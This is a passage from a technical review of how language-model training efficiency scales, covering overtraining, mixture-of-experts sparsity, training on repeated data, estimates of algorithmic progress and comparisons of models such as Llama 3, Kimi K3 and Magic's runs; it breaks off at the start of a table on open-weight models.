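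Counting operations understates the financial case for overtraining. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and Sardana and colleagues note that chips may then use as little as 1 per cent of their arithmetic capacity, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in training. They estimate that a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters, processing 2 trillion tokens, uses only 1.3 per cent more operations than the model that needs the fewest, but costs 36 per cent more than the cheapest one.

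### Tests of very long training

DeepMind fitted its formula almost entirely to runs with fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. To test higher ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on at most 1,000, without repeating any text. Loss kept falling throughout, and average scores on a broad set of tests kept rising.

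They saw this as a lack of evidence for a critical model size, below which no amount of data lets a small model match a compute-optimal one. But the result doesn't count against such a limit. The refitted Chinchilla formula has one, and it also predicts that the loss of a 150-million-parameter model would fall by about 0.1 between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. To find the limit, researchers would have to train a small model until it either matched a particular larger one or clearly stopped improving.

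The experiments also showed that formulas fitted to ordinary runs exaggerate the benefit of very long ones. When the team fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it implied that a quarter-size model needs about 1.3 times the compute. Including the longest runs raised this to about 1.8 times. Both figures are well below the 4.5 times implied by DeepMind's runs, so the compute needed for a much smaller model is uncertain by more than a factor of two. In all these fits, halving the model's size requires less than 30 per cent more compute.

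Sardana and colleagues grouped their models by tokens per parameter and plotted loss against compute. The lines for 20 to 500 tokens per parameter were almost parallel. A developer who overtrains every generation to the same degree has a higher loss at each compute budget, but gets about the same proportional improvement from ten times the compute.

Lower pretraining loss is useful only if the model is still better after post-training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. They fine-tuned these copies by training them further on a small set of examples of how to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion.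 Afterwards it was about 3 per cent worse at following instructions and 2 per cent worse on a set of science questions. It performed at the level of a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

The copies came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. To remove the learning-rate difference, Springer and colleagues trained separate models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, which did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. At first, the gains from longer pretraining outweigh this growing fragility, but later they may not. Smaller adjustments during fine-tuning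 do less damage, but the model also learns less.

The team saw no such decline in two 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But those models were trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B and 1,900 for Llama 3 8B. The experiments also didn't include reinforcement learning, so they are a reason to test overtrained models after post-training but don't establish a general limit on overtraining.

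### How sparse models save compute

Overtraining makes a model cheaper to run by removing parameters. A mixture of experts instead leaves most of them idle for any one token.

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component followed by a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. In a mixture of experts, many smaller or equal-sized blocks, called experts, replace the single feed-forward block. For each token, a router scores every expert and picks the few with the highest scores. The layer combines those experts' outputs and passes the result to the next layer, where another router makes a new choice. During training, developers usually add a penalty that discourages the routers from sending most tokens to the same few experts.

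Sparsity is the share of experts not used for a given token. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models with sparsity from zero to 98 per cent, with compute budgets from 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so they could be trained on more tokens with the same compute.

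The loss formula that Abnar and colleagues fitted gives a rough estimate of the gain. The table uses it to compare a sparse model, with one active expert out of 20 in each layer and 1e21 FLOP of training compute, with the dense model that needs the least training compute to reach the same predicted loss.

| | Sparse model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1e21 FLOP | 7e21 FLOP |
| Active parameters | 1.9 billion | 8.5 billion |
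| Total parameters | 29 billion | 8.5 billion |
| Training tokens | 90 billion | 140 billion |

The sparse model needs about a seventh of the dense model's compute, but more than three times the memory and almost two thirds as much text. These figures are approximate because the dense model uses more compute than any run in the experiments, and because the formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the runs used to fit it but only 68 per cent in a separate set of runs at 98 per cent sparsity.

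This sevenfold saving came from a change in design and is close to a whole tenfold step in compute. But a developer can get most of it only once, because a model that already leaves 98 per cent of its experts idle can't be made much sparser. Abnar and colleagues also found that dense models did better on reading comprehension tests than sparse models with the same pretraining loss, possibly because dense models do more computation per token. Letting a sparse model write out its reasoning may narrow this gap.

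The main drawback of sparse models is the memory they need. All the experts have to be loaded, since any of them may be needed for the next token, and large models have to spread them over many chips that constantly exchange data. Abnar and colleagues did not account for memory or communication. When they held total parameters fixed instead, the best sparsity depended on model size, and dense models were best for most budgets up to about 500 million parameters. *Joint Scaling Laws for Mixture of Experts*, however, reports that under some memory limits a sparse model still reaches a lower loss than a dense one.

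*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reproduced the main sparsity result in new training runs. Greater sparsity again raised the best total size, lowered the best active size and reduced the loss at all five budgets. The paper argues against choosing a design by loss per operation alone, because the model with the lowest loss per operation may not be the best one for a real cluster of chips.

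Developers of large open models have nevertheless moved towards greater sparsity. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, this took about 3e24 FLOP, while a dense model with a trillion parameters would have taken about 31 times as much on the same text. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes on the model, Moonshot's experiments showed that adding experts consistently lowered the loss at fixed compute. The company gave the model 384 experts, 50% more than the earlier DeepSeek-V3, but kept the number active at eight.

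Kimi K3, the successor to K2, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of K2. This gain came from a new attention design, better data and other changes as well as sparsity, so it doesn't measure sparsity's contribution alone. K3 uses a smaller share of its experts than K2 (1.8 per cent, down from 2.1) but a larger share of its parameters (about 3.7 per cent, up from about 3.2), so it is less sparse by the second measure.

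K3 also illustrates the memory problem. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, notes that Moonshot trained the model to work with parameters stored in a 4-bit format. If every parameter takes half a byte, the whole model fills 1.4 terabytes, as much as ten of Nvidia's H200 chips can hold, and processing users' text takes additional memory. A dense model with 104 billion parameters would need about as many operations per token as K3 but would fit on one chip.

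### Training on the same text many times

Overtraining and sparsity both raise the number of tokens per active parameter, and the supply of good text grows more slowly than compute. A developer that runs short of text can train on the same data for several passes, called epochs.

In 2023 the standard practice was a single epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to about four epochs were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, and that the benefit of further epochs faded. To describe this, they replaced the number of tokens in the loss formula with a smaller "effective" number:

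effective tokens = U × (1 + r × (1 − e^(−R/r)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and r is a fitted constant. When R is small, each additional epoch adds almost U effective tokens. As R grows, the total number of effective tokens approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + r).

In this formula, another epoch may be useless but can never do harm. Real models can get worse, because they start to memorise the training text at the expense of predicting new text, which is known as overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. They added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula, which in its simplest form is

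penalty = P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. Repetition therefore costs more when the model is large for its data.

To test the formula, they used it and two earlier formulas to choose models, then trained those models. The table shows the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP. Lower perplexity, like lower loss, is better.

| Formula followed | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
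|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.7 billion | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.95 billion | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The largest model performed best, although it was trained for the fewest epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised putting more of the extra compute into epochs than into parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to a choice of method in Muennighoff's analysis, and their formula also fitted Muennighoff's data better.

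Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly, by comparing each run on repeated text with a run of the same model on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about four or five epochs when a model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300. Going over one part of the text several times before moving to the next gave much worse results than full passes. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* found that repeating only part of the training data can seriously damage a model, especially when a moderately large part recurs many times.

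For a developer with a fixed dataset, more compute eventually stops helping, according to the formula that Chai and Xiong fitted. As compute grows, the best model size and the best number of epochs increase together until the gains stop. With 500 million unique tokens, the formula gives the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, which takes about 2.6e18 FLOP. Under the formula, adding more parameters or epochs beyond that point makes the model worse. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) also concludes that the best model size for a fixed dataset levels off as compute grows.

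In November 2026, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues at Q Labs reached the opposite conclusion in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*. They found that, for a fixed dataset, the best model size and the best number of epochs both keep growing with compute. The two studies differ mainly in how they handled weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero throughout training and so discourages memorisation. Chai and Xiong kept one training recipe for all their comparisons, while the Q Labs team fitted rules for raising weight decay as models grew and trained for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues had already seen part of this effect when a tenfold increase in weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent. The point at which compute stops helping therefore seems to depend on the training recipe as well as on the amount of text.

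The Q Labs team also averaged the predictions of several models, a method called ensembling. Some of the models were copies saved at different points in one training run, which adds no training compute, and others came from separate runs. Averaging lowered the loss further, but each use of the ensemble requires running every model in it.

The team extrapolates its formula to a dataset of 5 trillion tokens and a compute budget of 1e29 FLOP. The result is about 1.75 quadrillion parameters across all the models in the ensemble, roughly 7,000 times the 250 billion that the Chinchilla rule gives for 5 trillion tokens. The comparison is uneven because the ensemble would use about 13,000 times as much compute as the Chinchilla model, which would need only 7.5e24 FLOP to train once through the data. With unlimited fresh text, the Chinchilla rule would give about 29 trillion parameters at 1e29 FLOP,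 which reduces the gap to a factor of about 60.

The experiments cover a far smaller range. Vegesna and colleagues tested their rules for weight decay and learning rate at 16 times the compute used to fit them, and came within 0.01 of the best loss. One of the datasets behind those rules had 50 million tokens, 100,000 times fewer than the dataset in the extrapolation. A budget of 1e29 FLOP is about 2,600 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The experiments are good evidence that better settings let small models gain more from repeated text, but they provide little evidence of how a model with a quadrillion parameters would behave.

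Very long training on repeated text may also be limited by time. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated data works best with smaller batches than developers normally use. Fewer chips can work on a small batch at once, so a developer can't finish the run sooner just by adding chips. The paper extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens could take more than 20 years to reach its near-optimal stopping point. Larger batches would shorten the run but reduce the improvement in loss.

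## Experiments that measure how fast training becomes more efficient

Scaling experiments hold the training recipe fixed, but developers also improve the recipe. If a new recipe needs only a third of the compute to match the old one's result, it has a compute multiplier of 3. With the same compute, it does as well as the old recipe would with three times as much. Effective compute is the actual training compute times this multiplier.

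Suppose a developer's training recipe becomes three times as efficient every year while its largest run stays at 1e25 FLOP. After one year, a run of that size matches a run of 3e25 FLOP with the original recipe, and after two years it matches 9e25. The developer's effective compute grows tenfold in about 25 months without any added chips. If the developer also triples its training compute every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year and the tenfold increase takes about 13 months.

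This substitution works only if the multiplier really is 3 at 1e25 FLOP. Most of the published measurements come from far smaller runs.

### An estimate from 231 past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the first estimate for language models from historical data. They collected the size, training data, publication date and test loss of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year:

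effective parameters = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

effective tokens = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the fitted rates of progress. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which means training efficiency multiplied by about 2.7 each year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to yearly multipliers of 6.3 to 1.8.

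Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive because nothing in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold. They also estimated that physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so most of the growth in effective compute came from larger training runs.

Historical data can't separate the two causes cleanly, since the models with the newest methods also tended to be the largest. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho later conceded that the statistics also relied on a weak assumption, that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the estimate is that training becomes about 3 times more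 efficient each year, with an interval from 1.5 to 64 times.

Later estimates vary just as widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 needed to reach a given capability, and gives 16 to 60 times a year. That estimate includes gains from post-training, and it measures progress in reaching a level that someone else has already reached, which is easier than setting a new record. Ho's own best guess, with post-training included, is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. At 3 times a year, efficiency alone gives a tenfold gain in about two years, and at 60 times a year in under seven months.

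### Retraining with older components

Experiments can separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger runs. In an ablation study, researchers remove or replace one component of a training recipe, train the model again and measure the difference. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced components of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer with older ones, one at a time, and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

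| Component | What it does | Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps the signals between layers at a steady size | Applied before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | Adjusts the parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Decides how strongly each unit responds | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
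| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of adjustments over the run | Several common schedules | Under 1.05 |

These sizes fit Amodei's description of what companies find. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes him as saying that multipliers are frequently about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and once in a while about 10.

The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues put back four older components at once: the normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original because the parts around it don't fit. Multiplying gains from separate ablations will therefore tend to overestimate the total.

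### Gains that grow with compute

If most improvements are this small, a 22,000-fold gain is hard to explain. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the rest of the gain in what they call scale-dependent improvements, whose multipliers grow with the size of the training run.

The largest was the transformer itself. Before its introduction in 2017, leading language models used a design called the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory. The team trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, then fitted a curve to the reducible loss of each:

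reducible loss = A/C^α

The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the multiplier, which is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's. It is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute, so every tenfold increase in C multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The LSTM needed about 8 times the transformer's compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times to reach 2.5.

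A transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer. Improvements to the transformer since 2017 therefore save about the same proportion of compute at every scale the team tested.

The other scale-dependent change was the move from the 2020 rule for dividing compute to the Chinchilla rule. The team calculated the multiplier for this change from DeepMind's original loss formula. The two rules give equally good models at about 1e19 FLOP, but the Chinchilla rule has a multiplier of about 1.9 at 1e21 FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3e22 FLOP. The calculation assumes that developers had followed the 2020 rule exactly, which many hadn't. At Gopher's budget it gives a multiplier of about 14, but the 2020 rule would have called for about 770 billion parameters, and DeepMind's model had 280 billion. Ho and colleagues estimate that the change reduced the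 compute needed for frontier models by a factor of two to four.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for the training budget of a notable model in 2023. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, the better split of compute between parameters and data 3.7, and everything else 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the gain comes from the first two changes, which both depend on scale. Without these gains, an LSTM would need about 4.4e25 FLOP to match a 2023 model trained with 1.3e22, which is more than Llama 3.1 405B took.

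The next table shows how much the total depends on the size of the runs. The middle figure comes from *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a 2026 follow-up by Gundlach.

| Compute at which the recipes are compared | Gain from 2012 to 2023 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1e16 FLOP | About 20× | 1.3× |
| 1e18 FLOP | 155× | 1.6× |
| 1.3e22 FLOP | 3,360× | 2.1× |

The last row is much less certain than the others. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments took about 2e17 FLOP by the 6ND formula, so the last row requires extrapolating by a factor of about 65,000. If the gap between the two exponents is a quarter smaller than measured, the total falls to 485, and if it is a quarter larger, the total rises to 35,860. The team also acknowledges that better tuning might have improved the LSTM, since there is little research on how to scale one. The two scale-dependent changes still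 account for most of the gain in all these variations.

These figures may understate how much progress depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant multiplier of 2 for mixtures of experts from earlier papers, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports that the advantage of mixtures of experts over dense models grows with compute. It predicts a multiplier above 7 at 1e22 FLOP for a model that activates 3.1 per cent of its experts. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, also concludes that Gundlach and colleagues probably understated the role of scale.

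Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline design. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. Efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't rise relative to a dense transformer, which the team assumes is half as efficient at every scale. The developer has found nothing new, so a fast trend measured against an old design is no evidence that next year's recipe will beat this year's.

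### Better data and better models

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data, but an experiment published in September 2026 tested data and model recipes together. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a publicly documented model recipe and a public dataset. They then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest, UltraFineWeb, contains pages that a trained classifier selected as useful from a far larger web crawl.

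Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 1e19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one multiplied training efficiency by 12.0, or by 1.51 a year. Switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one multiplied it by 3.7, or by 1.24 a year.

Together, the newest recipe and dataset multiplied training efficiency by 1.57 a year, or by about 15 over the six years. As in the ablations, the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 can't be multiplied to get the combined gain, since that would give 44.

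The benchmarks probably favoured some datasets. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because such material helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions. The results may also differ in larger runs. Filtering out poor text helps small models more because they have less capacity to spare. A large model can absorb more poor text, and strict filtering may leave it so little data that it has to repeat the same pages many times. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering harmful once compute is large enough. Many improvements to model recipes were also meant to keep large runs stable and would show little benefit in small ones.

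Gundlach doubts that better text explains most of the gain. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, matched the largest GPT-2 model on one benchmark with fewer than 30 billion tokens of newer web text, compared with about 100 billion, by his estimate, in the original run. But OpenAI had trained on a small dataset many times over, while Karpathy used fresh text and a better ratio of tokens to parameters. Gundlach suspects that better text accounts for a factor of only two to four when the amount of data is the same. The rest would come from using more data and repeating it less.

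### Whether efficiency can replace compute

An improvement that multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale can substitute for compute, because a developer benefits in full without making its training runs larger. A scale-dependent improvement saves the most compute only for a developer whose runs are growing. Between 2012 and 2023, the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year. If compute had stayed flat, the measured gain in efficiency would have been much smaller. A forecast that applies the historical rate of efficiency gains to a future with flat compute therefore credits better methods with gains that partly depended on growth in compute.

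Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the error is small in the figures that companies use. Davidson examines whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025, then uses better methods and 3e25 FLOP to train another in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a multiplier of about 3. To remove the effect of scale, it could test the 2026 methods at 1e25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match that smaller run, the multiplier at constant compute is 2.5.

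The two figures are close because little time and little growth in compute separate the models. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted support this reasoning. Even the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the most scale-dependent gain they measured, grows by a factor of only about 1.5 when compute triples. Once a company has adopted the transformer, it compares its next model with an earlier transformer, so its figures no longer include the growing lead over the LSTM. Estimates that cover a decade can still include that lead.

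Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and the article asks them to publish the figures needed to check his guess. The reply also covers only how to measure improvements a company has already found. Finding them may require large runs too. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory that looked unimportant when researchers tested it on small models in 2019 but became valuable as models grew. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI.

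Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before its article with little growth in training compute, which favours the view that efficiency can substitute for compute. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain the improvement, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### From tiny runs to the frontier

A run of 1e26 FLOP is ten million times larger than the largest runs in the experiment on data and model recipes. That is seven tenfold steps, so even a small change in the multiplier at each step would compound. The multiplier of 3.7 for model recipes would reach 7.2 at 1e26 FLOP if it grew by 10 per cent per step, or fall to 1.8 if it shrank by 10 per cent per step.

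The drift can be larger than this for optimisers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers after careful tuning. The fastest had a 1.4-fold speedup over AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters but only a 1.1-fold speedup on models with 1.2 billion. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, the larger models need 144 times as much compute, which is little more than two tenfold steps. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that one family of optimisers beat AdamW on small models with large batches but lost this advantage on a model with 720 million parameters. Two other optimisers kept a clear lead at that size.

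Results from a public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, are more encouraging. Volunteers try to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on fixed data as quickly as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Gundlach estimates that the compute needed at this scale has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since GPT-2. The savings were nearly as large when contestants' methods were applied to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, doubts that all of the methods will work in larger models.

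## Comparisons in which smaller or cheaper models match larger ones

Comparisons between finished models show efficiency gains at full scale, which tiny experimental runs can't. But two finished models usually differ in size, data, design and post-training at once, so these comparisons are not controlled experiments.

### Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, nine months after Llama 2. In *Llama 3 8B is better than Llama 2 70B*, Saplin compared the post-trained versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 70 billion on four benchmarks, and Llama 3 scored higher on all four. Meta also published scores for the base models, which have only been pretrained, and on those Llama 2 does better.

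| | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 8.4e23 FLOP | 7.2e23 FLOP | 6.3e24 FLOP |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.7 | 66.6 | 79.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 65.7 | 61.1 | 81.3 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 87.5 | 78.5 | 89.7 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 70.2 | 58.4 | 79.7 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 72.6 | 66.8 | 79.0 |

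The base version of Llama 3 8B scores lower than that of Llama 2 70B on all of the 11 tests except BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. When both models are post-trained, the smaller one leads by wide margins, such as 62.2 to 25.6 on the coding test HumanEval. Some of that lead probably comes from weak post-training of Llama 2 70B, or from its trouble with the test format, since its MMLU score fell from 69.7 before post-training to 52.9 afterwards.

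Llama 3 8B has 89 per cent fewer parameters than Llama 2 70B but took only 14 per cent less compute to train. According to the loss formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, an 8-billion-parameter model never reaches the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, however long it trains. Better text or better training methods must therefore also have helped wherever Llama 3 8B matched Llama 2 70B.

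### Models that took less compute to train

In September 2026, Magic, a small company that develops coding models, reported a much larger saving in compute. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares its base models with leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million training a model with ten times as much compute, and that model had a lower loss than any of the open models Magic tested.

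Magic measured loss in bits per byte of text instead of per token because models split text into tokens differently. It fitted a scaling law to its own runs and used it to find how much compute it would need to match another model's loss. The multiplier is the other model's training compute divided by that amount.

Magic used three kinds of test text:

- code from its own codebase and from private codebases it had acquired from other startups
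- recent research papers with few citations
- step-by-step solutions to private maths problems, which Kimi K3 wrote and Magic filtered for correct answers

The company removed any document that shared a 96-character passage with its training data. It couldn't do the same for the training data of the open models, so any remaining overlap favours the open models.

The table compares two of Magic's runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which took 9.7e24 FLOP to train. The last four rows break down the research papers by subject.

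| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Magic, 1.6e23 FLOP | Magic, 1.6e24 FLOP | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48 |
| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45 |
| Maths solutions | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127 |
| Computer science papers | 0.437 | 0.425 | 0.400 | 120 |
| Engineering papers | 0.403 | 0.405 | 0.383 | 48 |
| Physics papers | 0.422 | 0.431 | 0.406 | 29 |
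| Maths papers | 0.354 | 0.367 | 0.342 | 21 |

The multiplier varies sixfold with the kind of text. The smaller Magic run was still behind DeepSeek V4 Pro on physics and maths papers, but well ahead on computer science. The multiplier also depends on the model used for comparison. On the maths solutions, it is 127 against DeepSeek V4 Pro but 15 against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which predicted the solutions better than DeepSeek's model despite taking less compute. Across all the tests and the four open models, the multipliers range from 12 to 127.

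Part of the gain comes from choosing training text for a particular purpose. Magic wants to automate coding and AI research, and gives low priority to local news, sports and facts about notable people. In its comparison across 167 narrow domains, it groups local news, world knowledge and law separately from software engineering and AI research. A developer that wanted a model equally good at everything might not get the same multipliers.

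The saving also applies only to the final run. Magic lists three runs with earlier versions of its recipe, which used a total of 6.5e24 FLOP, two thirds of the compute used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro. The company attributes its progress to the combined effect of tens of changes to the design, optimiser, training objective and data. It found that many changes that improved tiny models did not help big ones, so it needed large runs to find the efficient recipe.

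Meta reports a similar kind of gain for Muse Spark, the model that followed Llama 4. According to *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta rebuilt its pretraining methods over nine months and can now reach the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Meta got this figure by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models. The figure applies to the training recipe and doesn't mean that Muse Spark itself took a tenth of Maverick's compute. Magic reads Meta's results as a smaller, 3.3-fold improvement over Kimi K2, a stronger baseline.

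Moonshot used its efficiency gain to build a more powerful model rather than to reduce training compute. Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2 but has 3.3 times as many active parameters. Even if both models had been trained on the same amount of text, K3 would have taken more than three times K2's compute. Including the efficiency gain, its effective compute would be about eight times K2's. *Kimi K3* still places the model behind the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

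### The densing law

These cases each compare a few models. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, looked for a trend across 29 open base models. They defined a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same benchmark score. Density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so a model with 4 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

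To build the reference family, Xiao and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They fitted a formula to predict the loss on benchmark answers from parameters and tokens, and an S-shaped curve to turn that loss into a score. Most of the small models did no better than guessing, so they used larger open models to fit the S-shaped curve. They calculate a model's effective size by working backwards from its score, through the curve and then the formula, assuming that the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens.

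The highest density achieved by any model rose exponentially with its release date:

ln(maximum density) = At + B

Here t is time in days and A is about 0.007. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by A, or 99 days (3.3 months). At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about 13-fold in a year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched or beat Mistral-7B, released in September 2023, with about a third of the parameters.

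The growth in density combines real gains in efficiency with a shift towards longer training. The law doesn't separate the two, so the growth can't be read as a 13-fold annual fall in training compute. Because the reference models are all trained on 1 trillion tokens, training a model on more text raises its density even if the recipe hasn't improved. On the refitted Chinchilla formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model therefore has a density of 2.9, although it takes five times as much compute to train.

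In some comparisons over longer periods, the newer model does take less compute to train. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that runs on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. In May 2024 this was Llama 3 70B, which scored 10 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. By May 2026 it was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 47 even with its parameters heavily compressed. V4 Flash took about 2.6e24 FLOP to pretrain, 40 per cent of Llama 3 70B's compute. It has four times as many parameters in total (284 billion) but activates only 13 billion of them for each token.

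### How long open models take to catch up

The delay before an open-weight model matches the best closed one is another measure of how quickly a capability spreads. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the day its parameters became public with the release date of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

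| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
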